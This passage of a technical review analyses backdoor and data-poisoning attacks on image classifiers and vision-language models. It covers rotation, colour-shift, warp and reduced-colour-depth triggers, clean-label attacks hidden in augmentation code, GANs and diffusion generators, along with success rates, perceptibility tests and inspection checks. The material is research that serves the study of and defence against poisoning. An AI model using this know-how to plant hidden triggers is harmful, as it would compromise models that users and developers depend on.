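P is not a strict ceiling on the attack success rate, although Wu and colleagues treat it as one. The success rate is the share of images that the model assigns to the target label, and an ideal classifier would choose that label whenever P exceeded 50%. For the three triggers in the table, P passes 50% at 38, 30 and 33 degrees. Test images start with slightly different tilts, so turning them by β leaves some above that angle and some below it. On these assumptions, the attack would succeed on about 1%, 49%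 and 89% of images. The pattern is the same as in the table, but the 45-degree trigger is less reliable than 99.6% suggests. Clean accuracy would hardly suffer, since only about 1 clean image in 2,000 is naturally tilted beyond 33 degrees in the attacker's direction.

The model also explains why the best angle at test time can be larger than the one used in training. The log-odds rise by β/σ² with each degree of x. With a 45-degree trigger, a tilt of 60 degrees is about 3 times rarer than a tilt of 45 among poisoned images but about 2,600 times rarer among clean ones, so the larger tilt is stronger evidence of poisoning.

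Wu and colleagues prove that the best test angle would be 180 degrees if training data were unlimited. Real training sets contain too few extreme tilts for a model to learn this. With the 15-degree trigger, for example, a training set of 50,000 images would contain only about five poisoned images and three clean ones tilted beyond the 38-degree switch. The researchers therefore expect the best test angle to be only moderately larger than the training angle. In one of their experiments, a model trained with a 15-degree trigger was most vulnerable at 20 degrees.

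If the test angle is fixed, however, training with a larger angle doesn't help, because the log-odds are highest when the two angles are equal (β = x). At a test angle of 30 degrees, a model trained with a 45-degree trigger gives the target label a probability of 23%, compared with 48% for one trained at 30 degrees. Flynn and colleagues found a similar effect for fixed patterns. When they held the test trigger's strength constant and raised the training trigger's strength, the attack success rate first rose and then fell, both in their theory and in ResNet-18. They give a different explanation, which is that strongly triggered images become so easy to classify that they stop affecting the weights.

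The angle model is heavily simplified. It assumes that the classifier can read the angle perfectly and recognise every object at any tilt, and that all classes have the same spread of angles. It also treats angles as points on a line, so it gives opposite answers for rotations of 180 and −180 degrees, even though they produce identical pictures.

The advantage of a larger test angle also depends on the bell curve's very thin tails. Under a Laplace distribution, which makes extreme tilts less rare, the log-odds would stop rising at β, so a larger angle would not help. Real collections may also contain photographs taken with the camera on its side, which would add a cluster of clean images near 90 degrees.

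The same reasoning applies to colour inversion. If a share q of the clean images are inverted and correctly labelled, an inverted image has the target label with probability ρ/[ρ + (1 − ρ)q]. When ρ is 1%, this probability is 91% if q is 0.1% and about 50% if q is 1%.

### How readily networks register transforms

A real network has to learn to detect the angle of an image. Gidaris and colleagues trained networks to recognise quarter turns and found that they focused on eyes, noses, tails and heads, roughly the same regions as networks trained to name objects. They then kept the early layers of a rotation network fixed and trained only its last block to name the objects in CIFAR-10. This network reached 91.16% accuracy, compared with 92.80% for the same design with all its layers trained on object names. Judging a picture's orientation and naming its contents evidently use much the same features,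 so an object classifier may need to learn little extra to detect a tilt. However, the rotation networks had an easier task than a backdoored model because all their training images were used to teach rotation.

Other networks encode how an image was processed without being trained to. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied 47 image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. They processed ImageNet photographs in different ways and, leaving the encoders unchanged, trained a linear classifier to identify the processing from those numbers alone. With some encoders trained to match pictures to text, the classifier identified the amount of JPEG compression (six options), sharpening (three) and resizing (three) with more than 80% accuracy.

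Ramos and colleagues did not test rotation, blur or inversion, but sharpening is roughly the opposite of blur, and resizing usually blends neighbouring pixels, as a 45-degree rotation does. The traces could also help or harm object recognition, depending on how the processing correlated with the objects in the training images. A label-changing attack creates such a correlation deliberately. Their experiments suggest that the most sensitive encoders were sensitive because their training lacked strong augmentation, which fits the idea that training on correctly labelled transformed images teaches a network to ignore the transforms.

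A network can also learn a trigger very quickly. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-10 under each of nine backdoor attacks, at a poisoning rate of 10%. The loss on the poisoned images always fell faster than the loss on the clean ones, and for six attacks it was almost zero after two epochs. It generally fell faster for more successful attacks. Li and colleagues argue that an effective trigger has to be easy to learn, because otherwise the attacker would need many more poisoned images.

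None of the nine triggers was a rotation, blur or inversion. The poisoning rate was also high, with as many poisoned images as a whole CIFAR-10 class contains. Li and colleagues found that the loss on poisoned images fell faster at higher rates, so the contrast may be smaller at 1%.

### Trigger or natural feature?

A model learns that a tilt means "cat" in much the same way as it learns that antlers mean "deer". Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels alone. The training images were odd but plausible, and their labels were correct. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the model more likely to answer "cat". They also added a tennis ball to pictures of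 other things and got the answer "tennis ball" without changing the training data. An algorithm given only images and labels has no basis for classifying the hat as a backdoor and the ball as a natural feature.

This pessimism applies even to a label-changing rotation attack. People can see that a tilted 7 labelled 0 is wrong only because they already know what a 7 is. An algorithm without that knowledge would find that tilted strokes go with the label 0, just as closed loops do.

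Every defence therefore depends on an assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues identify several common ones. Some defences assume that poisoned images form a separate group in the network's internal values, and others that the trigger is small or has a certain shape. Some assume that poisoned images don't improve accuracy on clean ones, an assumption that clean-label attacks can violate. Others assume that a model can reach good accuracy using only features found in many training images. Rotating the whole image breaks the assumption that the trigger is small.

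Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as how much adding one training image with that feature changes the model's output on images that have it. A successful trigger must be strong at some point as poisoned images are added, because adding them raises its effect on the model's output from small to large. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and they see no reason why a defence should flag the attacker's feature first.

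They tested this on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, none of which used a whole-image transform. In seven, the estimated strength separated poisoned from clean images almost perfectly. In the eighth, which had a poisoning rate of 5%, the model had already learned the trigger so well that additional poisoned images made no difference. Training on smaller random subsets fixed this. However, the method takes a lot of computation, as they trained 100,000 models for each version.

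For transform-based triggers, defenders can often make the simpler assumption behind data augmentation, that the transform leaves the correct label unchanged. They can then transform some correctly labelled images and check whether the model's mistakes are concentrated in one class. A clean model may also misclassify many transformed images, but its mistakes are less likely to all fall in the same class. This check covers only the transforms that defenders think to try.

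## Experiments on trigger strength and naturalness

In theory, an attacker does best with a trigger that changes the image strongly and rarely occurs in clean data, but both properties make the triggered image look less ordinary. Researchers have measured how much less often an attack succeeds with a smaller rotation, and others have designed triggers that people can hardly see. Some of these subtle triggers work almost every time, but the attacker usually needs to control far more than a few training images.

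### Rotated signs and faces

Wu and colleagues tested rotation on traffic signs and faces. The signs came from GTSRB, a German collection with 43 sign types and 39,211 training photographs. Without poisoning, their network classified 97.68% of the test signs correctly. For the faces, they used 100 people from a collection of YouTube videos, with 100 training pictures of each, and adapted two existing face-recognition networks, VGGFace and FaceNet. Both recognised every clean test face.

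The experiments cover two versions of the attack. In the single-class version on signs, every poisoned image shows a stop sign labeled "speed limit 20", and the backdoor only has to work on tilted stop signs. In the multiple-class version, the poisoned images come from many classes and the backdoor should work on any tilted image. This is harder, so the experiments use higher poisoning rates for it.

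These results are better evidence about tilt than those of Rance and colleagues because the rotated pictures have no black corners, although the background still tilted with the sign. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Source of poisoned images | Poisoning rate | 15° | 30° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs only | 0.01% | 14.69 | 61.97 | 69.25 | 64.81 |
| Stop signs only | 0.025% | 57.03 | 73.08 | 79.01 | 86.29 |
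| Stop signs only | 0.05% | 65.92 | 87.16 | 90.00 | 92.46 |
| Many types of sign | 0.3% | 32.27 | 59.74 | 61.67 | 65.39 |
| Many types of sign | 1% | 57.69 | 79.54 | 80.68 | 80.54 |
| Many types of sign | 3% | 71.96 | 87.87 | 88.87 | 88.30 |
| Many faces (VGGFace) | 0.1% | 1.40 | 38.60 | 94.70 | 95.90 |
| Many faces (VGGFace) | 0.5% | 28.60 | 87.40 | 97.20 | 99.80 |
| Many faces (VGGFace) | 1% | 56.40 | 95.30 | 99.70 | 99.80 |

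The lowest rate for signs, 0.01%, amounts to four images. Four mislabelled stop signs at 45° were enough to make the network misread 69.25% of stop signs at that angle. With four images at 15°, it misread only 14.69%. On signs, most of the benefit of a larger angle came between 15° and 30°, and going beyond 45° made little consistent difference.

The 45° result is a little surprising, because a stop sign's outline is a regular octagon, which looks the same after a 45° turn. The network must have detected the rotation from the lettering or the background.

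Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on signs and by at most 0.3 points on faces. The largest drop, 0.96 points, came from the 15° trigger at a poisoning rate of 3%. At the same rate, larger angles reduced accuracy by 0.25 to 0.36 points. The 15° trigger, the smallest tilt, was also the least effective for the attacker. Wu and colleagues suspect that it reduced clean accuracy more because it overlaps with ordinary photographs that are already slightly tilted.

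The single-class results on faces are less reliable than they look. At 45°, one poisoned picture among about 10,000 gave a success rate of 100% with both networks. But each person had only ten test pictures, so 100% apparently means ten out of ten. A backdoor with a true success rate of 75% would get that score in about 6% of such tests.

### One tilt or forty-three?

The multiple-class attack on signs used far more poisoned images in total than the single-class attack, but the two needed similar numbers per type of sign to reach similar success rates. At 45°, the single-class attack had success rates of 69%, 79% and 90% with about 4, 10 and 20 poisoned stop signs. The multiple-class attack had success rates of 62%, 81% and 89% with about 118, 396 and 1,213 poisoned images, an average of about 3, 9 and 28 for each of the 43 types of sign.

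This suggests the network learned the tilt more or less separately for each type of sign. If it had learned a single "tilted" feature for all signs, 118 examples should have worked much better than four. The comparison is rough, since the poisoned images may not have been evenly spread and stop signs may not be typical.

The results for faces were different. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, only ten pictures were poisoned, showing at most ten of the 100 people. But VGGFace assigned 94.7% of all faces at 45° to the target person, so the effect of the tilt must have carried over to people with no poisoned pictures. The difference could be because all faces have the same basic layout, whereas signs differ in shape and symbol, or because of the face networks' earlier training on many other faces. The shared internal feature for tilt that the theory needs to cover rotation may therefore exist in some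 networks and be largely missing in others.

### How strong the trigger has to be

To find a way to predict which angles would work, Wu and colleagues also measured an unpoisoned model's loss on images rotated by angles from 0° to 180° and compared the loss at each angle with the success rate of a backdoor using that angle. The success rate generally followed the logarithm of the loss. The success rate rose steeply over a range of about 20 degrees, and in one setting it went from 0% for a 30° trigger to almost 100% for a 50° trigger.

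On traffic signs, angles with an average loss above 0.1 worked well. This is a low threshold, since a loss of 0.1 on a single image means that the model gives the correct label a probability of about 90%. The average could include a few bad mistakes, but a tilt can evidently serve as a trigger even when a clean model still classifies most tilted signs correctly.

Once trained, the backdoor responds to a range of angles. In the multiple-class test on signs, a model with a 30° trigger assigned at least half the images to the target class at every angle from 25° to 45°. With a 90° trigger, the range was 75° to 110°. An attacker therefore doesn't need to tilt a sign precisely, but a sign knocked crooked could also set off the backdoor by accident.

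### Making a small tilt reliable

*BATT* used a rotation of only 16° as its trigger. The attack rotates 5% of the training images by this angle and gives them the target label. It rotates the other images by random angles between −10° and 10° and keeps their labels. With ResNet-18, the success rate was 99.70% on CIFAR-10 and 99.97% on GTSRB. Clean accuracy fell from 92.26% to 90.35% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.51% to 97.32% on GTSRB. A sideways shift of six pixels worked equally well as a trigger when the other training images were shifted by at most three.

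If only the poisoned images were rotated, the network could reduce its loss by assigning every tilted image to the target class. When the training data also includes correctly labelled images tilted by 8° or 10°, that rule produces errors, and the network has to distinguish between angles to reduce its loss further.

It is hard to tell how much this contrast contributed. Wu and colleagues reached only 71.96% on signs with a 15° trigger, but they used a different network and a poisoning rate of 3%. A run without the random rotations would have isolated their effect, but *BATT* does not include one.

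The corners left empty by rotation could matter here as well, since *BATT* does not describe how the software filled them. If it filled them with black, a 16° rotation would blacken about 10.6% of a square picture, or 108 of its 1,024 pixels, and a 10° rotation would blacken about 75. The network could then have separated the two groups by the amount of black, without using the tilt of the object.

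Angles near 16° also set off the backdoor, though less reliably. The training data contain no added tilts between 10° and 16° and none beyond 16°, so they don't determine the exact angles at which the target label should begin or end. A network's output usually changes gradually as its input changes, so the network also gives the target label to some images tilted at these unseen angles.

Very small trigger angles fail because they conflict with correctly labelled images. Suppose the attacker chose 5° and rotated the other images by up to 10° either way. Training images rotated by between 4° and 6° would then include the poisoned 5% of the set, which have the target label, and about 9.5% of the set with correct labels. A network that couldn't distinguish angles within this range would do best to give the correct label. *BATT* describes poisoned images with such small tilts as outliers that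 reduce both attack success and clean accuracy.

### Measuring what people can't see

A 16° tilt is still easy to see. Other researchers have tried to find changes that viewers would overlook, and they usually judge these by how similar the triggered picture is to the original. Three measures are common:

- PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is 20 log₁₀(255/e) decibels, where e is the root-mean-square difference between the pixels of the two images. Higher values mean a smaller change.
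- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions. Identical images score 1.
- LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two images. Lower values mean greater similarity.

Brightening every pixel by 10 levels gives a PSNR of about 28 decibels. Randomly moving each pixel up or down by 10 levels gives the same PSNR, although the first image looks slightly bright and the second looks grainy. All three measures also require the original image, which someone who sees a triggered image normally doesn't have. They measure how much an image has changed, which is only indirectly related to whether it looks suspicious.

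### Colour shifts within limits

*Color Backdoor* adds the same three numbers to the colour coordinates of every pixel. The researchers found that large shifts looked unrealistic and small ones were hard for a network to learn, so they used a search program to find a compromise. For each candidate shift, the program briefly trained a stand-in model and recorded its loss on the poisoned images. It penalised candidates whose average PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS fell outside set limits.

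At a poisoning rate of 5%, the chosen shifts succeeded on 96.27% to 99.70% of images across four datasets, compared with 83.54% to 92.02% for randomly selected shifts. The chosen shifts' success rate on ImageNet, one of the four, was 98.16%, so a whole-image trigger can work on much larger photographs than those in the first test by Rance and colleagues.

The attack reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet from 71.67% to 69.11%. At a poisoning rate of 3%, accuracy was 70.28% and attack success was still 96.44%. Ordinary photographs vary in colour because of lighting and camera settings, so some may resemble triggered ones. That would explain the loss, but the experiment did not test it. The researchers judged naturalness from the three measures and sample pictures, so they did not establish how often a person would notice the colour shift.

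### A slight warp

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) used a slight distortion of the image as the trigger. The attacker places a grid of 16 points over the image and moves each a little in a random direction, and the rest of the image shifts smoothly with them. Every triggered image gets the same distortion. With 10% of training images poisoned, the attack's success rate was between 98.78% and 99.86% on four datasets.

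Nguyen and Tran tested whether people could see the warping trigger. They mixed 25 photographs of traffic signs with warped copies, explained the attack to 40 people, and asked them to identify the warped pictures. The participants mistook 38.6% of the warped pictures for genuine ones and 17.4% of the genuine ones for warped. Their overall error rate was 28%, compared with 50% for guessing. For four older triggers, including patches and faint reflections, the overall error rate was at most 7.7%. Participants who spotted the warp usually noticed a round sign that wasn't quite round or a straight edge with a slight curve.

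The similarity measures would not have predicted this. At the strength used in the attack, example pictures had a PSNR of only about 20 to 23 decibels, lower than if every pixel had been brightened by 10 levels. PSNR compares pixels at fixed positions, so it drops sharply when an edge moves slightly, though people tend to overlook such shifts.

When Nguyen and Tran weakened the warp, attack success fell. They explain that the network then treats the few poisoned images as ordinary pictures with wrong labels, much as *BATT* explains why very small rotation angles fail. They also trained the network on correctly labeled images with other random warps. When they left these images out, the attack worked about equally well, but the network had learned the traces that warping leaves in individual pixels rather than the warp itself. A high success rate is therefore not enough to show which feature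 of a transform a model has learned.

### Fewer shades of colour

Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, made an even smaller change. Their trigger reduces the number of possible values in each colour channel from the usual 256 (eight bits) to 32 (five bits) by rounding. Rounding alone moves a value by at most about four levels, so 100 becomes about 99. Because rounding can leave visible bands in smooth areas such as the sky, they also used dithering, a standard technique that spreads each pixel's rounding error over its neighbours.

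They repeated the human test with the same design. Participants were wrong about 50.7% of the altered pictures and 48.1% of the genuine ones, so they were effectively guessing. The overall error rate for the warp in this second test was 30.9%, close to the original result. Both tests used only 25 photographs of traffic signs, and photographs of other things might show the changes more clearly.

The network still responded to the trigger, with a success rate of at least 99.79% on all four datasets. The rate stayed high when the trigger kept six bits but fell at seven, where rounding changes a pixel value by at most about one level.

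Both studies also tested the more demanding label rule, which changes class y to y + 1. On CIFAR-10, the success rate dropped from 99.55% to 93.36% for the warp and from 99.91% to 94.32% for reduced colour depth. The lower rates are just below the models' clean accuracy of 94.43% and 94.73%, as expected when a model must recognise the object as well as the trigger.

### The price of looking natural

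The four most reliable attacks above differ mainly in what the attacker must control:

| Trigger | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, traffic signs | Viewers' errors on triggered images | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 16° | 99.70% | 99.97% | – | All training images |
| Colour shift | 97.55% | 99.70% | – | 5% of training images |
| Slight warp | 99.55% | 98.78% | 38.6% | The whole training process |
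| Reduced colour depth | 99.91% | 99.96% | 50.7% | The whole training process |

An attacker who only wants the images to pass for routine augmentation loses almost no reliability, because even strong transforms pass and the attacker can choose the one the network learns most easily. This disguise works only during training, because nobody expects augmentation in an image that a user submits for classification.

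An attacker who wants the picture to look unaltered needs a change that the network detects easily but people don't notice. Weakening a given kind of change makes the attack less successful, as the experiments with weaker warps and seven-bit colour show. But people and networks are sensitive to different things, and reduced colour depth exploits that difference. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary training struggles to learn such a small change, so they used a special method that required full control of training.

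The warp may also work better when the attacker controls training. When *BATT* tested the warp by poisoning only the data, at a rate of 5%, the success rate on traffic signs was 67.66%, compared with 98.78% in the original study. The lower poisoning rate could also explain some of the difference.

Natural triggers are hardest to make reliable when they are common in ordinary photographs. Nguyen and Tran rejected rotation and changes of perspective as triggers because cameras produce them all the time. Better training doesn't help an attacker who uses such common triggers, because correctly labelled photographs with the same look outweigh the poisoned ones.

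*BATT* shows how far an attacker can loosen this limit. A tilt of 16° is not especially strange in a photograph, but it works as a trigger because the attacker keeps the added tilt of all other images within 10°. That requires control of the whole dataset, so the stated poisoning rate of 5% understates what the attack requires. An attacker can also settle for a narrower goal. Wu and colleagues needed only four images for a backdoor that had to work only on stop signs.

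### Does the trade-off hold in newer models?

Vision-language models take an image and a written prompt and produce text. Developers often build them by connecting a trained image network to a language model, then fine-tune the combination on example conversations. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested backdoors in two such models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers added about 200 poisoned examples to 20,000 clean ones (a 1% poisoning rate), and later about 1,000 (5%).

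The experiments compared three triggers: a small patch of noise, a sine-wave stripe pattern, and a cartoon blended into the whole image at 20% opacity. The table shows how often each trigger made the model refuse to answer.

| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5, 1% poisoned | Qwen2.5-VL, 1% poisoned | LLaVA-1.5, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 0.0% | 5.2% | 99.0% |
| Sine-wave stripes | 0.0% | 14.0% | 98.8% |
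| Blended picture | 97.3% | 64.3% | 99.4% |

The stripes failed where the blended picture succeeded, but they probably aren't subtle, although *BackdoorVLM* describes them that way. The two human tests on traffic signs included a striped trigger, and participants were wrong about only 2.6% and 2.2% of the pictures. If the strength setting of 40 in *BackdoorVLM* is the wave's amplitude on the usual scale of 255, the PSNR is about 19 decibels. This makes the experiment weak evidence of the same trade-off. It is better evidence that some triggers are harder to learn than others, and that more poisoned examples can make up for this.

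The success rate also depends on which parts of the model are trained. In the comparison above, the image network stayed fixed, so the rest of the model could use only the traces of the trigger that this network passed on. In a further test with the noise patch at 5%, the goal was to make LLaVA-1.5 describe every triggered image as the Mona Lisa. The success rate was 59.5% with the image network fixed and 98.4% with the whole model trained.

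In *FreqDoor*, Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026) studied visibility more directly. Any image can be described as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine texture. Their trigger makes some of these patterns slightly stronger or weaker to match a second picture, but doesn't move them, so shapes stay where they are. After training the models, they varied the share taken from the second picture and measured how often the attacker's text appeared in the output.

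| Share from the second picture | PSNR (decibels) | SSIM | LLaVA | InstructBLIP | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 0.93 | 20.4% | 31.6% | 24.4% |
| 15% | 28 | 0.90 | 46.8% | 84.4% | 89.6% |
| 25% | 24 | 0.86 | 55.2% | 94.0% | 99.2% |
| 35% | 21 | 0.80 | 54.0% | 92.0% | 99.2% |

Up to a share of 25%, a more visible trigger worked better in all three models. Larger shares altered the image more without helping the attacker. When Prodhan and colleagues changed only the broad patterns, the attack succeeded 50% to 56% of the time, with a PSNR of 29 decibels. Changing only medium or fine patterns raised the PSNR above 45 decibels, but the attack succeeded at most 4% of the time.

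These figures probably exaggerate the trade-off, because the researchers did not retrain the models for each setting. Their standard share was 15%, and a model trained with a 5% share might respond to that share much more reliably. Prodhan and colleagues call the trigger imperceptible based on PSNR and SSIM, but this is weak evidence, since PSNR poorly predicted what people could see in warped images.

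Even at the standard setting, the attack relied on controlling the training and poisoning 40% of the examples. In the main tests, it succeeded 98.4% to 99.8% of the time on one set of captioned photographs, but only 54.5% to 89.3% of the time on a larger and more varied set. Newer models therefore seem to face much the same trade-off, at least for this kind of trigger. Neither study used rotation, blur or a uniform colour shift, so it is still unclear how many poisoned examples a vision-language model would need to learn one of those triggers.

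## Versions that keep the labels, and what inspection can reveal

A rotated 7 labeled 0 is plainly wrong, so anyone who looks at the augmented data can see evidence of the simple transform attack. The two other attacks by Rance and colleagues don't change any labels, and other researchers have since built more attacks of this kind. Checking the labels won't expose them, but their designers had to solve a problem that the simple attack avoids.

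### Why correct labels make a backdoor harder to plant

If the target class is "cat" and the attacker adds a trigger only to pictures of cats, which keep the label "cat", then both the trigger and the cat predict the label. Learning the trigger would therefore barely lower the training loss of a model that already recognises cats.

The loss shows how large the difference is. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 on a picture of a cat, the loss is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, and learning the trigger can reduce the loss by at most that much. In a label-changing attack, the picture might show a dog with the label "cat". A model that ignores the trigger might give "cat" a probability of 0.01, for a loss of about 4.6, which is about 460 times as large. The trigger is the only feature that reliably removes this loss.

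The attacker can also poison fewer images, because they must all come from the target class. With ten classes of equal size, the poisoning rate can't exceed 10%, and with 196 the limit is about 0.5%.

Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, tested a version of the *BadNets* attack that left the labels unchanged. Its average success rate over six small image collections was 5.96%. On a ten-class subset of CIFAR-10 it was 8.44%, which is no better than chance. They tuned all the older attacks to be hard to see, so a more visible patch might have done better. Still, the same kind of trigger works almost every time when the attacker can also change the labels.

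One established remedy, from *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, is to distort the target-class pictures until the model struggles to recognise them and has to rely on the trigger. An attacker who controls the augmentation step has other options.

### A generator that swaps the picture

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks trained against each other. One generates images, and the other classifies images as real or generated. Developers can use the generator to augment their training data. For example, the DAGAN generator takes a real image and some random numbers and produces a new image of the same class, so a developer with a few handwritten 7s can make many more.

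Rance and colleagues trained a DAGAN that did this for every digit except 1. When it received a 1, it sometimes returned another 1 and sometimes a 0 with a small added pattern. The surrounding code gave each new image the label of the image that went in, so the classifier trained on patterned zeros with the label "1". (One formula in the paper has the two digits the other way round, but the description of the training images is clear.)

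Rance and colleagues call this a clean-label attack, which it is in the sense that nothing edits a label. But the label describes the original image, not the altered one the classifier trains on. The classifier therefore learns from mislabeled images, as in an ordinary label-changing attack, and the trigger is just as useful for reducing the loss.

They tried three settings on MNIST and on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. For Omniglot they used 50 characters, with only 15 training images per character. All figures are percentages.

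| Share of target-class images replaced | Clean accuracy, MNIST | Attack success, MNIST | Clean accuracy, Omniglot | Attack success, Omniglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 99.25 | 0.00 | 84.14 | 0.00 |
| 25 | 75.91 | 38.60 | 53.10 | 73.33 |
| 50 | 83.30 | 99.65 | 29.66 | 53.33 |
| 75 | 60.33 | 85.12 | 26.21 | 100.00 |

The best MNIST result, a success rate of 99.65%, came with a 15.95-point drop in clean accuracy. The model made 1,670 mistakes on the 10,000 ordinary test digits, compared with 75 for the baseline. Any developer who knows what MNIST models normally score would see that something was wrong, though they might blame the generator's quality rather than suspect an attack.

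The Omniglot success rates are all multiples of 1/15 (11/15, 8/15 and 15/15), so the test probably used very few triggered images, and the differences between the rates mean little.

Rance and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because the malicious DAGAN has a harder task. A genuine DAGAN copies the features of its input without having to identify the class, while the malicious one has to recognise a 1 and then draw a different digit from scratch. They also think that at the 25% and 75% settings the generator learned to add the trigger either always or never, so the remaining examples only disrupted its training.

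Part of the accuracy loss may come from the generated images rather than the backdoor. The MNIST baseline has exactly the same accuracy as the baseline for the simple transform attack, so it was apparently trained without a generator. Training with a benign DAGAN would have shown how much of the loss came from the generated images and how much from the attack.

### Choosing the random numbers

The second attack by Rance and colleagues leaves the labels and the kind of image produced unchanged. It uses AugMix, which puts an image through several random chains of simple transforms and blends the results with the original, in proportions that are normally also random.

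A training image affects a model only through the gradient, which determines how the weights shift at that step. Two batches of very different images can shift the weights in nearly the same way. An earlier attack took advantage of this by choosing the order in which a model saw clean images. The AugMix attack instead chooses the blending proportions. If g_b is the gradient that a batch with an openly planted backdoor would produce, and g_a is the gradient from the correctly labelled AugMix batch, the routine looks for proportions that make

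‖g_b − g_a‖

small. The model never sees the openly poisoned batch. Because the routine can't inspect the developer's model either, it estimates both gradients with a stand-in model that it trains in parallel.

Rance and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on clean CIFAR-10 images for ten epochs and then gave it ten malicious batches. With 128 images per batch, or 1,280 in total, the attack success rate was 95.77% and clean accuracy was 79.10%, 4.73 points below the baseline. With 32 images per batch, the success rate was 84.73%. Rance and colleagues attribute the difference to the routine having more proportions to adjust in a larger batch.

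This result is striking, but the test favoured the attack. The baseline model reached only 83.83%, compared with 94.43% for the ResNet-50 in the simple transform test, so it was far from fully trained and may have been easier to alter. The reported figures are also for the model after its ten malicious batches, so we can't tell from them whether the backdoor would survive many more epochs of ordinary training.

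When Rance and colleagues sampled proportions at random and looked for a good match, the gap between the gradients hardly shrank. An AugMix routine that has not been tampered with is therefore very unlikely to plant such a backdoor by accident.

In both the GAN and the AugMix experiments, the trigger was an added pattern, and augmentation only delivered it. These attacks therefore provide little evidence about whether a rotation or a blur could work as a trigger with correct labels.

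### A different distortion for each class

*Flareon* comes closer to answering that. Its altered routine performs ordinary augmentation, then shifts the pixels of most images very slightly. The pattern of shifts depends on the class, so cats get one distortion and dogs another. Every label stays correct, and the model learns to treat each distortion as further evidence for its class. To make the model classify a dog as a cat, an attacker applies the cat distortion to the dog's image. Because each class has its own distortion, the attacker can choose any target class after training, whereas the other attacks fix it in advance.

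Like the warp that Nguyen and Tran tested, this trigger moves pixels instead of adding a fixed pattern. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded 98.81% of the time. Accuracy on clean images was 95.21%, compared with about 96% for models trained with similar augmentation and no backdoor.

The attack makes up for the weak incentive to learn the trigger by altering 80% of the images in the standard setting. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, one version of the trigger succeeded 94.27% of the time when the routine distorted 85% of the images, but only 43.75% of the time when it distorted 70%. The simple transform attack succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 while altering 10% of the images.

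The attack needed the ordinary augmentation in the same routine. Without it, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 dropped to 65.91%, and clean accuracy was 78.23%, compared with 92.26% for an unattacked model also trained without augmentation. The researchers attribute this to the model overfitting even easier shortcuts in unaugmented images.

*Flareon* shows that altered augmentation code can plant a backdoor without changing any labels. The equivalent attack with a familiar transform would be an augmentation routine that tilts only the cat images. That should work for the same reason, but these experiments didn't test it. A 45-degree tilt in only one class would also be much easier to notice than a shift of less than a pixel or so.

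### Generated training images

Newer augmentation pipelines use large image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which start from a noisy version of a picture and remove the noise in steps. Xiang and colleagues studied this setting on small datasets, some with only 100 photographs per class. The generator made four new images from each original, and the classifier trained on the originals and the new images together.

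The attack inserts a small, learned change into the generator's internal representation of a picture partway through generation. The remaining steps smooth the change into a normal-looking image. Only images from the target class are altered, so their labels are still correct. The attack poisons 20% of that class, which is about 2% of the training set if there are ten equal classes.

The attack's success rate averaged 71.74% over six collections, compared with 25.31% for the best older clean-label attack, and clean accuracy hardly changed. The success rate ranged from 98.27% on the CIFAR-10 subset down to 39.91% on photographs of 196 car models. Xiang and colleagues attribute the low figure to the number of classes, which is consistent with the fact that 20% of one class in 196 is only about 0.1% of the images.

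Most of the older attacks worked worse on generated images than on real ones. COMBAT, one of the stronger ones, averaged 22.70% on real images and 7.86% on generated ones. To explain this, Xiang and colleagues measured how much probability a clean model gave to the correct class after the trigger was added. A high value means that the image is still easy to recognise, so a model can classify it correctly without learning the trigger. On their ImageNet subset, the value for existing attacks rose from 0.33 on real images to 0.45 on generated ones, and their own attack brought it down to 0.38.

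This can't be the whole explanation. On a collection of pet photographs, the value barely moved, from 0.29 to 0.30, yet COMBAT's success rate fell from 18.08% to 4.40%. On the ImageNet subset, the new attack also did much better than COMBAT had on real images (72.44% against 40.89%), even though its value was higher.

Xiang and colleagues told 20 participants what triggers usually look like, then asked them to find the one poisoned image in each group of five. The participants chose wrongly 80.22% of the time, about the same as the 80% expected from guessing. Generated images often contain small oddities anyway, which makes a trigger harder to notice.

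The attack is less convenient at inference time. The trigger is a change inside the generator, so the attacker apparently has to run each picture through the altered generator before submitting it, and can't simply submit a photograph of a road sign.

### What each check would find

A developer can examine an augmentation routine in three fairly easy ways: reading its code, comparing each label before and after, and looking at the output images. The table shows what each could reveal. "Yes" means that the evidence is there to find, though a busy developer might not notice it.

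| Version | Change to the image | Label | Location of the attack | Reading the code | Comparing labels | Viewing the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, blur or inversion | Transformed | Changed | Code | Yes | Yes | Yes, beside the labels |
| CutMix | Combined with another image | Changed | Code | Yes | Not by itself | Yes, for a viewer who knows the mixing rule |
| GAN | Sometimes replaced by another digit with a pattern | Kept | Generator weights | No | No | Yes, beside the labels |
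| AugMix | Blended in chosen proportions | Kept | Code | Yes | No | No |
| Class-specific distortion | Pixels shifted slightly | Kept | Code | Yes | No | Unlikely |
| Altered image generator | Newly generated with a hidden trigger | Kept | Generation process | Only if the developer has the code | No | No |

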